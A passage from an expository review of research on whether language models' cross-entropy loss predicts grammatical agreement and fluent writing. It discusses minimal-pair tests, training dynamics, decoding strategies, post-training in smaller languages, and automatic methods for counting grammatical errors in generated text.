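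The effects were uneven, for example on agreement. One version left out sentences whose subject contained a prepositional phrase, like "The keys to the cabinet are…". Accuracy on this type of sentence fell by 7.9 points for the Transformers and 23.2 for the LSTMs. Another version left out sentences with certain nouns as their subject, and accuracy fell by 6.4 points for the Transformers and 3.8 for the LSTMs.

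Perplexity on the test sentences was no better a guide. The LSTMs had lower perplexity on BLiMP's sentences than the Transformers did, but were slightly worse at ranking the correct sentence above the incorrect one.

### More text and larger models

These three studies trained only small English models, with at most 135 million parameters. For Basque, Urbizu and colleagues trained nine models with 4, 8 or 12 layers on 5, 25 or 125 million words. They tested these models on sentences by learners of Basque, paired with their teachers' corrections. The models follow the BERT design and predict hidden words from the text on both sides. Their loss therefore differs from the next-token loss used elsewhere, though both are the average negative log-probability of the correct tokens.

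The table gives each model's lowest held-out loss and its accuracy at that checkpoint. If two checkpoints tied for the lowest loss, the table uses the later one.

| Layers | 5 million words | 25 million words | 125 million words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | loss 6.0, accuracy 74.7% | loss 4.4, accuracy 87.5% | loss 3.5, accuracy 89.6% |
| 8 | loss 5.8, accuracy 72.0% | loss 3.9, accuracy 91.5% | loss 3.0, accuracy 94.7% |
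| 12 | loss 5.2, accuracy 81.9% | loss 3.7, accuracy 91.0% | loss 2.6, accuracy 95.6% |

Models in the same column share a tokenizer, so their losses are directly comparable. In the last column, accuracy rises each time loss falls. The other two columns each contain one exception, and the one for 25 million words is tiny. Comparisons along the rows are less exact because each corpus had its own tokenizer, but the differences are large and all in the same direction. Adding text helped more than adding layers. The 4-layer model trained on 125 million words beat the 12-layer model trained on 5 million, although it had about an eighth as many parameters.

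MultiBLiMP covers many more languages but does not report the models' overall loss. Llama 3 70B was significantly better at agreement than Llama 3 8B in 48 languages and significantly worse in none. Larger models in a family normally have lower loss, so this result fits a link between loss and agreement, but it can't show how much agreement improves for a given fall in loss.

*Heterogeneity in Formal Linguistic Competence of Language Models* (Renduchintala and Bhatia, 2026) shows that a model's average score can improve while its accuracy on some constructions stays below chance. A GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters scored 74.8% on BLiMP after training on 100 million tokens of English web text, and 80.1% after training on 10 billion. But one construction remained at 23% and another at about 37%, both well below chance. On the second, Llama 3 70B reached only 49.6% after training on more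 than 15 trillion tokens. The paper doesn't report these models' losses, but training on a hundred times as much text should have lowered GPT-2's loss considerably.

### Adding examples of difficult constructions

Perhaps these constructions were too rare in the training text. To test this, Renduchintala and Bhatia trained a new model for each of the nine types of BLiMP pair on which their GPT-2 model scored below 50%. They kept the total amount of training text the same, but replaced 1% of it with machine-written documents that contained the construction. As a control, they trained another model with random machine-written text as the 1%.

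| Construction | Original text | Random addition | Targeted addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Ever* in the scope of *only* | 20.9% | 17.0% | 69.4% |
| *There* with *all*, *every* or *each* | 23.4% | 12.6% | 51.8% |
| *What* or *that* before a distant gap | 23.8% | 24.6% | 41.2% |
| *Ever* in questions | 30.8% | 25.2% | 44.2% |
| Reflexive before its noun | 37.2% | 44.7% | 78.9% |
| Question about part of a subject clause | 40.4% | 31.3% | 52.2% |
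| Echo question ("You bought which car?") | 45.3% | 44.6% | 63.2% |
| Question about part of two joined clauses | 46.5% | 40.7% | 62.4% |
| Reflexive with a misleading noun nearby | 49.0% | 50.4% | 46.0% |

Accuracy rose for eight of the nine constructions, but only four ended clearly above chance. Two stayed below 50% and two finished barely above it. The gain for questions about part of a subject clause may have little to do with the added examples, since a model given extra examples of *ever* in questions also reached 49.5% on this construction. The strongest result was for reflexives that come before their noun, where about 30 examples, in 0.01% of the training text, raised accuracy from 37.2% to 72.3%.

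The only construction that did not improve is the one that most resembles agreement. In "The women who met Alice hurt themselves", the reflexive has to match *women*, not the nearer *Alice*. Renduchintala and Bhatia suggest that the distance and the misleading noun make this rule especially hard to learn from a few examples.

They report that the average BLiMP score stayed about the same or rose slightly, but they do not report the loss. As with the rare word forms discussed earlier, any direct effect on the loss would have been tiny. The added text contained about 3,000 examples of each construction in 100 million tokens. Even if a construction were as common in held-out text, and the loss on each example fell by 2 nats, the average loss per token would fall by only 0.00006 nats.

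### Sentences that a model predicts badly

MultiBLiMP allows a comparison between sentences in many languages with rich morphology. Jumelet and colleagues used linear regression to predict how much higher a log-probability Llama 3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and the Goldfish models gave the correct sentence of a pair than the incorrect one. This difference was smaller for sentences with higher perplexity.

Part of this relationship between good prediction and good agreement is built into the calculation, because the probability of the correct verb affects both the sentence's perplexity and the strength of the preference. Suppose a sentence has ten tokens, and a model gives the correct verb a probability of 0.40 and the wrong one 0.05. The preference is ln 8, or 2.08 nats. If the probability of the correct verb falls to 0.10 and nothing else changes, the preference drops to 0.69 nats and the sentence's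 perplexity rises by 15%. The two measures would therefore be correlated even if the model predicted all the other words equally well. Calculating perplexity only from the words before the verb would avoid this problem.

The regression also combines sentences from different languages, whose perplexities are hard to compare, as the previous sections explained. A model that has seen little text in a language will tend to have high perplexity and handle agreement poorly in that language. Jumelet and colleagues adjusted for how common each language is on the web, but this only approximates its share of the training data. For Goldfish, the analysis also combines different models, because each language has its own.

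The other factors, some of them mentioned earlier, help to explain why perplexity alone is not enough to predict agreement:

| Factor | Effect on the preference for the correct sentence |
|---|---|
| Correct form has more pieces than the wrong one | Weaker |
| Noun between subject and verb matches the subject | Stronger |
| Noun between subject and verb does not match | Weaker |
| Greater distance between subject and verb | Not weaker |
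| Language is more common on the web | Stronger for Llama and Gemma, but not for Goldfish |

The effect of extra pieces may come partly from the scoring, which favours sentences with fewer tokens. The results for intervening nouns are harder to explain that way, because these nouns appear in both sentences of a pair. Those results suggest the models rely partly on nearby words, not only on the grammatical subject. The different result for Goldfish makes sense because its developers had largely equalized the amount of text per language.

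This evidence shows which sentences a given model is likely to handle badly, but not whether a model with a lower loss would do better on them. Some of these sentences, such as those with a misleading noun, do not necessarily have high perplexity.

### Frequency first, agreement later

A model's loss can fall during training because it has learned something that makes its grammatical agreement worse. In *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics*, Michaelov and Arnett (2025) followed English subject-verb agreement in PolyPythia, a set of models with 14 to 410 million parameters and ten training runs for each size. They looked separately at singular and plural subjects, with and without another noun before the verb.

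At first, the models nearly always preferred the more frequent form of a verb. Regardless of the subject, they chose *is* over *are* and *admire* over *admires*. In the training text, *is* occurs 2.06 billion times and *are* 0.82 billion times. A model that ignores the subject and gives these two forms probabilities of 0.72 and 0.28 has an average loss of 0.60 nats on this choice. Giving each a probability of 0.50 would give a loss of 0.69. Learning the frequencies therefore lowers the loss, even though the model chooses the wrong verb for every plural subject. On a test with equal numbers of singular and plural subjects, its accuracy is 50%, the same as guessing.

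Next, the models began to respond to the word just before the verb. They improved on "The athlete knows" but got worse on "The athletes near the bike know", where the preceding noun is singular. For single-token verbs, this change began around training step 128. The average over all sentence types did not reflect these gains and losses, as it improved little until steps 256 to 512. Accuracy rose for every type only later.

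Michaelov and Arnett do not report the overall loss. They point to earlier work in which models first learned the frequencies of single words, then of word pairs, then of longer sequences. Each step should improve prediction in most sentences, since a verb's subject is often right next to it. The overall loss can therefore fall for a while even as agreement gets worse in sentences where the nearest noun is misleading.

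Some wrong preferences last until training ends. In *How Large Language Models Get Stuck*, Manna, Snyder and Tabor (2026) trained Meta's OPT model on 100 million words of English and tracked whether it preferred BLiMP's correct or incorrect sentences, as shown by lower perplexity. The model preferred the correct sentences both early and late in training in 34 of the 67 categories. It started with the wrong preference and corrected it in nine, and preferred the incorrect sentences in both periods in the remaining 24. No category changed from the right preference to the wrong one. Most of this pattern was in place by about step 6,000 of 30,800.

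These failures are less common for agreement than for other rules. In 12 of the 14 BLiMP categories that test agreement, either between a subject and its verb or between a noun and a word like *this* or *these*, training ended with a preference for the correct sentences. Of the other two categories, one uses sentences in which a relative clause places a misleading noun before the verb, and Manna and colleagues attribute the error to common pairs of neighbouring words. The other tests irregular plurals, and there the average over the last five checkpoints did favour the correct sentences. Some of the 24 failures may come from the test itself. In several categories, the correct and incorrect sentences contain different verbs, so one sentence may be more probable for reasons unrelated to grammar.

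### Grammar after the loss stops falling

The Basque study reports both held-out loss and accuracy at every checkpoint, so the two can be followed together in a morphologically rich language. The results are for the 12-layer model trained on 5 million words. An epoch is one pass through the corpus.

| Epoch | Training loss | Held-out loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.3 | 11.3 | 48.2% |
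| 64 | 7.6 | 8.1 | 41.0% |
| 512 | 2.9 | 5.2 | 81.9% |
| 1,024 | 0.7 | 6.8 | 82.2% |
| 4,096 | 0.1 | 10.6 | 78.9% |
| 8,192 | 0.0 | 11.9 | 80.5% |

In the first 64 epochs, the loss fell by more than three nats while accuracy dropped below chance. All nine models went through such a phase, whatever their size or corpus. Urbizu and colleagues do not explain this drop, but the English results suggest a reason. If language learners tend to replace rare forms with common ones, a model that has learned only which forms are common will assign the learners' mistakes a higher probability than the correct forms.

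Accuracy then rose steeply as the loss fell below about 6.5. The models learned noun endings, verb forms and word order at around the same time. After 1,024 epochs, the 8-layer model trained on 5 million words reached 79.0% accuracy on noun endings, 77.4% on verbs and 83.3% on word order. With 125 million words, these differences disappeared.

After epoch 512, the 12-layer model overfitted, memorizing its training text and becoming worse at predicting anything else. By the end of training, its held-out loss was higher than after the first epoch, but it still chose the correct sentence in 80.5% of pairs. Overconfidence is a likely explanation, because it can raise the loss without changing which sentence in a pair gets the higher probability. Repeating training text thousands of times is extreme. Large models are usually trained on most of their text only a few times, but developers with little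 text in a language may have to repeat it much more.

Grammar can also keep improving after the held-out loss has reached its lowest point. Between epochs 512 and 1,024, the loss of the 8-layer model trained on 5 million words rose from 5.8 to 5.9, while its accuracy rose from 72.0% to 80.1%. The test had about 1,200 pairs after the researchers removed those whose sentences differed in token count, so the margin of error is roughly 2.5 points. The rise in accuracy is therefore too large to be noise from the choice of test sentences. In the 4-layer model trained on the same corpus, the loss fluctuated between 6.0 and 6.3 from epoch 1,024 onwards, while accuracy rose from 69.2% to 75.9%.

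With 125 million words, models of all three sizes reached their best accuracy and lowest loss at the last checkpoint. The usual practice of keeping the checkpoint with the lowest held-out loss would therefore have selected the most accurate one. For the 8-layer model with only 5 million words, it would have selected a checkpoint eight points less accurate than the best.

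## Why can a model that predicts well still write badly?

Cross-entropy loss and agreement accuracy are both measured on existing sentences. In free generation, a model continues from its own earlier output, and a program picks each token using the model's probabilities. The resulting text depends on how strongly the model prefers correct forms, how it continues after an error, and how the program picks tokens.

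### From ranking forms to writing them

A model can pass a minimal-pair test and still often write the wrong form. If it gives the correct adjective ending a probability of 0.6 and the only alternative 0.4, 40% of sampled endings will be wrong. A temperature of 0.5, which squares both probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1, lowers the error rate to 31%, and greedy decoding lowers it to zero.

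To measure what models are likely to write, Newman, Ang and colleagues (2021), in *Refining Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models*, took sentence openings from English agreement tests and tried out a thousand or so verbs in each, where the original tests used a handful. Their score adds up probabilities over all these verbs:

Score = Σ p(correct form) / Σ [p(correct form) + p(wrong form)]

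In their simplified example, a model continues "The keys to the cabinet" with *are*, *is*, *exist* or *exists*. It gives *are* a higher probability than *is*, but also gives *exists* a higher probability than *exist*. The two correct forms have a combined probability of 0.7. The model would score 100% on a test that uses only the verb *be*, and 50% on a test that uses both verbs. The new score is 0.7, the chance that a sampled verb is correct.

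The table shows results for GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2.

| Position of the verb | Original pairs passed | Pairs passed, all verbs | Probability on correct forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right after the subject | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| After a prepositional phrase | 0.96 | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| After a subject relative clause | 0.97 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| After an object relative clause | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.95 |
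| In a clause like "the author laughs" after "The pilots said" | 0.89 | 0.65 | 0.96 |

After a subject relative clause, as in "The author that likes the guards", the model passed 97% of the original pairs but put 18% of the probability on wrong forms. Newman and colleagues warn against comparing these figures directly, because the first is a share of pairs passed and the second is a share of probability. Still, the 18% is closer to how often a reader would see wrong forms in text sampled from the model.

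In the last row, the original pairs understate how grammatical the model's likely output is, because they may test verbs that the model would hardly ever use in that sentence. For example, BERT gave the incorrect *like* a higher probability than *likes* after "The senators that the skater", but it chose the correct forms of *meet*, *see* and other verbs that were more probable there. For very unlikely verbs, scores dropped by up to 40%.

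The first row probably overstates the errors because GPT-2's only context is the words before the verb, and "The officer experience" could begin "The officer experience is overwhelming". This ambiguity disappears when a phrase or clause separates the subject from the verb.

The score also leaves out the past tense, which lets a writer of English avoid most agreement decisions. In Russian and Ukrainian, past-tense verbs agree with the subject in number and, in the singular, in gender, so the same preferences could lead to more errors per page.

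Another way to test production is to ask for the inflected form of an invented word, as *Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy* (2025) did with people and models in English, Spanish, Catalan and Greek. People found English hardest, while the models did significantly worse in Catalan than in the other three languages. Catalan has far fewer speakers than Spanish but rather similar inflection, so the models' results fit the Tatar results, where exposure to the language mattered more than model size. But producing single words is easier than keeping a whole story consistent.

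### When one error leads to another

If a model gets 2% of its agreement decisions wrong, only 45% of its stories with 40 such decisions will be free of agreement errors (0.98⁴⁰). How many errors the other stories contain depends on what the model does after its first error.

The Romanian noun *vulpe* ("fox") is feminine, so "an old fox" is *o vulpe bătrână*. If a model writes the masculine article *un* by mistake, the adjective has to agree with either the noun or the wrong article. The agreement tests suggest that many models rely partly on nearby words, and such a model may continue with the masculine *bătrân* and later call the fox *el* ("he"). Each masculine form adds to the evidence in the text that the fox is male.

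In the next table, a model makes an error 2% of the time after a correct form, and its error rate after a wrong form varies. The numbers are invented.

| Error rate right after an error | Stories without errors | Errors per story | Errors per story that has any |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 45% | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| 50% | 45% | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| 90% | 45% | 5.5 | 9.8 |

All three models could have the same loss on error-free text and the same agreement accuracy, because neither measure involves sentences that continue after an error. Edited human text almost never contains *un vulpe*, so it has few examples for learning or testing how to recover from that error.

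Language models are trained on human text but continue their own output when they write, a mismatch that researchers call exposure bias. Braverman and colleagues (2020) studied how it affects a model's entropy, meaning its average loss on text it has sampled itself. In a well-calibrated model, this equals the loss on human text. According to *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, they proved that if a model has an excess loss of ε, the two can differ by as much as ε + √(εt) at step t. The square root dominates in long texts, so the possible difference roughly triples when a text becomes nine times as long. *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (2026) concludes from the same bound that, in the worst case, even a small cross-entropy may give little control over what a model generates.

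Braverman and colleagues found that entropy rose in practice, not only in the worst case, as the models of the time generated more text. In 2025, *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* repeated the measurement with four families of models, from 0.4 to 72 billion parameters. The models continued Wikipedia passages, stories and computer programs for up to 1,024 tokens. Their loss on the human-written continuations stayed constant or fell slightly from beginning to end, while the entropy of their own continuations kept rising.

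Larger models were hardly more stable when writing prose. According to the fitted curves, making a model ten times as large shrinks the gap between entropy and loss by only about 11% for prose, compared with about half for code. The paper's explanation is that a model occasionally writes a token it has rarely seen and can't continue sensibly from there. In a simplified version, the chance of writing a token that occurred only once in training is proportional to m^(1/α − 1), where m is the number of training tokens and α describes how quickly word frequencies fall from common to rare words. α is close to 1 for prose, so more data barely helps, and about 1.5 for code. Inflected languages, which the experiments did not include, have many more rare forms. This could make the problem worse, although tokenizers reduce it by splitting rare forms into familiar pieces.

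It is also doubtful that one wrong ending usually derails a text. A model with higher entropy spreads its probability over more continuations, and many of these may be grammatical. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* shows mathematically that the outcome depends on what counts as a failure. If every token has to match a target text, one wrong token makes the text a failure. If only the meaning matters, the text fails when the model can no longer get back to the intended meaning from what it has written. A reader will usually understand *un vulpe* despite the error, and the next sentence can return to the feminine.

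The same paper notes that, for some tasks, an outside check that occasionally corrects the text can slow the decline. For example, a grammar checker could repair *un vulpe* before the model continues. Researchers could test whether gender errors spread by inserting one into a human-written story and checking the model's next few agreement decisions. The entropy studies measured overall uncertainty, so they are only indirect evidence for this kind of drift.

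### Greedy decoding, repetition and hyperfitting

Greedy decoding avoids errors that come from sampling, but it makes models repeat words, phrases and whole sentences, as Holtzman and colleagues described in 2020. In *The Hyperfitting Phenomenon* (2024), Carlsson, Liu and colleagues show Llama 3.1 8B continuing an article about a cricketer by repeatedly stating how many matches he had played and runs he had scored. They know of no definitive explanation for such loops. Repetition is less common in translation and summarization, where the source text determines more of the content.

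Holtzman and colleagues proposed nucleus sampling, which samples only from the smallest set of likely tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen value, such as 0.9. Leaving out unlikely tokens also helps with agreement. Newman and colleagues found that, in one type of relative clause, a BERT model put 91% of its probability on correct verb forms overall, but 97% when they counted only the top 60% of its distribution.

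Nucleus sampling removes rare errors more reliably than frequent ones. If a model assigns a probability of 0.98 to the correct ending and 0.02 to the wrong one, a cutoff of 0.9 leaves only the correct ending. If the probabilities are 0.80 and 0.20, both endings remain, and a fifth of the sampled endings will still be wrong. Nucleus sampling can therefore eliminate agreement errors in one model and leave them as frequent as before in another, even if the two models differ only moderately under plain sampling.

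Cutting off unlikely tokens sets their probability to zero, so the loss becomes infinite when human text contains one of them. Lowering the temperature has a milder effect, but in the experiments in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, it still raised the loss on human text while reducing entropy. The paper proves that a model could in principle become calibrated without any increase in loss by adjusting each token's probability according to how uncertain the text after it would be, assuming another model can predict this uncertainty accurately. The procedure is not practical because it would need a separate predictor for every position and every token in the vocabulary.

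Carlsson and colleagues produced a much larger conflict between loss and quality. They took pretrained models and trained them 20 times over on the same 2,000 short passages of fiction, until the training loss was almost zero, which they call hyperfitting. The models then continued 300 English texts with greedy decoding, and raters compared each continuation with the original. The table gives perplexity on the openings of these texts and the share of continuations that raters liked at least as much as the original, for texts of 256 tokens.

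| Model | Perplexity before | Perplexity after | Liked at least as much, before | Liked at least as much, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama 1.1B | 245 | 467 | 4.9% | 34.3% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 34 | 545 | 17.1% | 45.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36 | 389 | 25.6% | 42.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 29 | 255 | 34.4% | 52.4% |

The 8-billion-parameter Llama also did better than its original version with nucleus sampling, which reached 38.5%. Memorization does not explain the improvement. Fewer than 2% of the generated texts shared more than ten consecutive tokens with the training passages, and blocking such copying hardly changed the ratings.

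Hyperfitting made the models more confident. On the complete original texts, the 8-billion-parameter Llama gave its top-ranked token an average probability of 48% before hyperfitting and 74% afterwards. When the human author had chosen a different word, the model now gave that word a very low probability, and its loss rose by about 2.1 nats per token. This penalty doesn't appear in generated text, because there the model writes its own top-ranked token.

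This is strong evidence that a higher loss can accompany better writing, but the texts may have improved largely because they were less repetitive. The raters judged English texts as a whole and did not count grammatical errors. Greater confidence could reduce agreement errors or make them more consistent, depending on whether the model already gives the correct ending the highest probability. For example, if the probability of a correct ending rises from 0.6 to 0.95, sampling produces fewer errors.

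### Native speakers' judgments after post-training

Most people use models that have gone through post-training, which can improve long texts while raising the loss. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* reports that instruction tuning lowered entropy, and that in the largest models entropy fell below the loss. Held-out loss is therefore a poor way to tell whether post-training has damaged a model's language. Developers often machine-translate English instructions and answers for languages that have few by native writers, and the translations may keep English phrasing.

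*Preferences for Idiomatic Language are Acquired Slowly — and Forgotten Quickly* (Kunz, 2026) tested this with pairs of Swedish sentences. The table shows how often an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with extra training in Scandinavian languages preferred the better sentence, before and after instruction tuning on translated data.

| What the worse sentence contains | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
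| A missing word or two swapped words | 98.6% | 98.2% |
| A learner's error, mostly in grammar or spelling | 94.7% | 94.1% |
| A learner's wrong choice of word | 90.2% | 87.5% |
| A wrong word in an idiom | 94.1% | 88.9% |
| A literal translation from English | 82.1% | 59.7% |

Grammar scores hardly fell, but the preference for natural Swedish over literal translation dropped by 22 points. The test had only 134 pairs, but the drop is too large to be explained by which pairs it included. Grammar scores fell somewhat more in much smaller models. One with 135 million parameters, trained only on Swedish, went from 88.8% to 86.6% on the learners' errors. These tests measure preferences between existing sentences, so they don't show how the models write.

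In *Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges* (Samuel, Øvrelid and colleagues, 2025), five native Norwegian speakers compared the fluency of answers from three models, all descended from Mistral Nemo 12B. Fluency covered both grammar and naturalness. The first model was the official instruction-tuned version. The other two had extra Norwegian pretraining and a short round of English instruction tuning. One of these was then trained to imitate machine-translated answers. The other was trained by reinforcement learning, in which it wrote several answers to each prompt and the official Mistral model graded them for general quality.

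The model trained with reinforcement learning beat the one trained on translated answers in 67.5% of comparisons, counting ties as half a win, and beat the official model in 91.8%. The model trained on translated answers beat the official one in 87.5%. Norwegian pretraining therefore seems to have mattered more than the choice of post-training method, although the official model's post-training differed too. Raters judged about a third of the comparisons between the two Norwegian models to be ties. Most of the remaining difference came from occasional traces of translation rather than frequent errors.

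Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own output, so it also reduces exposure bias. Samuel and colleagues attribute the better fluency mainly to the absence of translated answers, and a further experiment supports this explanation. When they translated the 1,000 English examples from the short first round into Norwegian and kept the reinforcement learning the same, the final model's score on an automatic measure of fluency fell from 94.2 to 91.0. On pairs where the raters agreed on a winner, this measure matched their choice 85.5% of the time.

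Across eight graders, the grader's fluency had almost no correlation (0.07) with the fluency of the model it trained. A grader with poor Norwegian can apparently recognize a good answer without passing on its own mistakes, as long as the model being trained never imitates the grader's text.

Norwegian and Swedish have modest inflection, but Basque has much more. *Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages* (Sainz, Perez and colleagues, 2025) reports 12,890 comparisons by about 1,680 Basque speakers, most with high or native proficiency, who judged language and content separately. The scores below come from a statistical model of the wins and losses in these comparisons, and the margins of error are mostly between 10 and 15 points.

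| Model | Language | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 783 | 766 |
| The same, plus Basque text and English instructions | 1,036 | 1,031 |
| The same, plus Basque text and translated instructions | 1,034 | 1,045 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, plus Basque text and English instructions | 1,083 | 1,127 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1,082 | 1,150 |
| GPT-4o | 1,093 | 1,183 |

Additional training that included ordinary Basque text raised the language score by about 250 points. The larger Llama then matched two leading commercial models of 2024 in language, though not in content. The language score did not differ measurably between instructions in English and instructions in machine-translated Basque. Sainz and colleagues mixed the instructions with ordinary Basque text during training, which may explain why this result seems to conflict with the Scandinavian ones. Kunz suggests mixing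 in ordinary text for Swedish too, but has not tested it.

Post-training can also improve grammar. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned four models to reason in Greek, and ratings of grammaticality rose for all four. Commercial models wrote most of the reasoning in the training data directly in Greek rather than translating it from English, which may be why the quality of the Greek didn't drop. Fine-tuning open models on Estonian, which has 14 cases, improved every ability tested in the *Estonian Native Large Language Model Benchmark* (2025), including inflection.

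The quality of such data depends on the model that writes them. In *Synthetic Instruction Generation for Low-Resource Nordic Languages*, Stenlund, Simonsen and colleagues (2026) compared machine-written instructions with human ones, using machine-written answers in both cases. Native speakers found the resulting models equally good in the largest Nordic languages, but the quality of the answers fell sharply in Icelandic. Stenlund and colleagues attribute the drop to the generating model's weak command of the language. Icelandic is the most heavily inflected of the major Nordic languages and has the fewest speakers, so we can't tell how much of the drop is due to its grammar and how much to scarce text.

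## How are grammatical errors counted in text a model has written?

Ratings like those of the Basque and Norwegian speakers show which model people prefer, but not how many endings each model gets wrong. Counting errors is harder than scoring minimal pairs, because a freely written story has no list of correct forms to check against. Researchers can find errors using hand-written rules, a parser, a corrected version of the text, a language model or a human reader, but none of these methods is fully accurate. A method's reliability is described by its precision, the share of flagged errors that are real, and its recall, the share of real errors that it flags.

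### Rule-based checkers

LanguageTool, the checker used for the Romanian fables, is an open-source proofreading program. According to *A Systematic Review of Automated Grammar Checking in English Language* (2018), it tags each word with its part of speech and then looks for sequences of tags that people have defined as errors. A Romanian rule could, for example, look for a masculine article before a feminine noun, as in *un vulpe* ("a fox"). The review describes the program as very precise but low in recall, because people write the rules by hand and covering most errors would take a great many rules.

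Coverage varies widely between languages. According to LanguageTool (2025), version 6.6 had 8,251 pattern rules for Catalan, 450 for Arabic and 66 for Belarusian. The free version supports Romanian and Ukrainian, but the LanguageTool help page does not list Finnish, Turkish, Hungarian or Czech. A rule may also cover only a small part of the error type it targets. For example, a rule for German subject-verb agreement added in an older release of LanguageTool initially handled only the verb forms *ist*, *sind*, *war* and *waren*. *A context sensitive real-time Spell Checker with language adaptability* (2019) reports that LanguageTool found no error in 42% of its German test sentences. That study was mainly about spelling, so recall for agreement errors could be higher or lower.

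Nadăș and colleagues turn the program's output into a score, where M is the number of errors it detects and W is the number of words:

S = 1 − M/W

*There's No Comparison* (2016) introduced a score of this kind for evaluating grammar correction. The next table applies it to two invented stories, each with 250 words and 60 places where one word has to agree with another.

| | First story | Second story |
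|---|---|---|
| Errors | 3 | 12 |
| Score S | 0.988 | 0.952 |
| Errors per agreement opportunity | 5% | 20% |

The second story has four times as many errors, but its score is only 0.036 lower. Most words in the denominator can't contain an agreement error, so even a story with all 60 decisions wrong would score 0.76. A model that avoids adjectives also has fewer endings to get wrong, so it can score higher than a model that gets a larger share of its endings right.

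Low recall compresses the differences further. If the checker finds only a quarter of the errors in the second story, it counts three, and the score is 0.988, the same as the first story gets from a perfect checker. If recall is equally low for both stories, the second still has four times as many detected errors, but recall may differ if the two models make different kinds of mistakes. M also includes spelling and style, so S can change without any change in grammar.

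### Checking agreement with a parser

A parser works out how the words in a sentence relate to one another, such as which noun is the subject of a verb. *Evaluating the Morphosyntactic Well-formedness of Generated Texts* (Pratapa, Anastasopoulos and colleagues, 2021) uses one to check agreement. Its method, L'AMBRE, learns the rules from a treebank, an annotated collection of sentences like the one behind MultiBLiMP, so nobody has to write them by hand. For each type of link, such as adjective to noun, it counts how often the two words match in gender, number, case or person. If they match more than 90% of the time, it treats this as a possible rule. It then keeps the most frequent rules, which together cover 80% of the agreement in the treebank. A similar procedure finds constructions that require a particular case or verb form.

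L'AMBRE then parses the text a model has written and calculates how often each applicable rule holds. In a faulty version of the German sentence for "I will read long books", the auxiliary verb doesn't match "I" in number, and the adjective doesn't match "books" in case. The sentence satisfies five of the seven applicable rules, so it scores 0.71. This score is closer to an error rate per opportunity than the LanguageTool score is, but the adjective alone accounts for three of the seven rules because it has to match in gender, number and case. For a whole corpus, L'AMBRE gives every rule the same weight, so a rule that applies ten times counts as much as one that applies ten thousand times.

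Linguists judged 17 of 20 Russian agreement rules to be almost always true, but only 6 of 18 rules for case and verb form. Parser errors are a bigger problem than unreliable rules, because most parsers learn from correct sentences and often mislabel incorrect ones. Pratapa and colleagues replaced one word in each Czech, Greek or Turkish sentence with another form of the same word. A standard program's accuracy in identifying the grammatical features of these words fell by more than 30%. If the program labels a wrong plural as the singular that the context requires, the error isn't counted.

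Training the parser on sentences with artificial errors helped only somewhat. The table shows how well L'AMBRE found errors that annotators had marked in texts by language learners. The last column can be calculated from the other two.

| | Precision | Recall | Flags per 100 real errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| German, standard parser | 32.6% | 29.6% | 91 |
| German, retrained parser and corrected rules | 40.0% | 34.1% | 85 |
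| Russian, standard parser | 18.5% | 20.9% | 113 |
| Russian, retrained parser | 18.5% | 25.7% | 139 |

The German totals are almost right only because false alarms roughly offset missed errors. With the retrained parser, 34 of the 85 flags are correct and 51 are false alarms. If a better writer made half as many errors in otherwise similar text, the method would find 17 of them and probably still raise about 51 false alarms, so the count would fall by only 20%, from 85 to 68. Some of the apparent false alarms may be real errors, since learner texts are often incompletely annotated.

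Many false alarms come from forms with more than one function. German *werden* is both the first- and third-person plural of an auxiliary verb, and the tagger almost always labeled it third person. L'AMBRE therefore flagged correct sentences with "we" as their subject. Correcting for such cases by hand raised precision by almost seven points. Romanian forms such as *bune* also have more than one function, so a Romanian version would probably need similar corrections.

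Despite these weaknesses, the scores can be useful for comparing systems. In a 2018 translation competition, the agreement score correlated with human ratings of the systems at 0.96 for Finnish, 0.91 for Czech and 0.71 for Russian. The correlation was only 0.07 for German. For Turkish, the score for case and verb form correlated negatively with the ratings (−0.31), which Pratapa and colleagues attribute largely to a poor parser. The human raters also judged whether translations preserved the meaning, so the correlations may be partly due to better systems being better at both grammar and preserving meaning.

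Pratapa and colleagues also tested whether each measure rated a corrected sentence above the learner's original. Perplexity did better than L'AMBRE and the LanguageTool score. So a language model's loss can be the best of these measures for choosing between two versions of a sentence, but it doesn't identify the error or its type.

### Correcting the text and classifying the edits

Another method is to correct the text and then count the changes. ERRANT, a widely used program for English, aligns the original with the correction and assigns each edit to one of about 55 types, such as a wrong verb tense. The survey *Chinese Grammatical Error Correction* (2025) explains that ERRANT can also compare a program's corrections with several human versions and keep the best match for each sentence, because there is often more than one good correction. The survey adds that the results depend on how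 one divides the changes into edits.

Correcting *un vulpe bătrân* to *o vulpe bătrână* ("an old fox") takes two edits, one to the article and one to the adjective, but both fix the same mistake about the noun's gender. A count of edits measures how much a proofreader has to change, so it would be two here even though there is only one underlying mistake. The difference matters most in long texts, where a model may repeat its first error many times.

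ERRANT needs a separate set of linguistic tools and rules for each language. *METC* (Matiddi, Drobot and Omelianchuk, 2026) replaces these with a single model trained on GPT-5.4's labels for edits in more than 200 languages. A program compares the original text with the corrected version, combines neighbouring changes into one edit, and separates punctuation changes from changes to the adjacent word. The model then gives each edit one of 42 labels. In "I dont like this cars", it labels the change from *dont* to *don't* as a misspelling and the change from *this* to *these* as an agreement error. METC has separate labels for wordiness, formality and tone, so researchers can exclude edits that only improve the style. But it has a single label for all agreement errors other than subject-verb agreement, so it doesn't distinguish errors in gender from errors in case.

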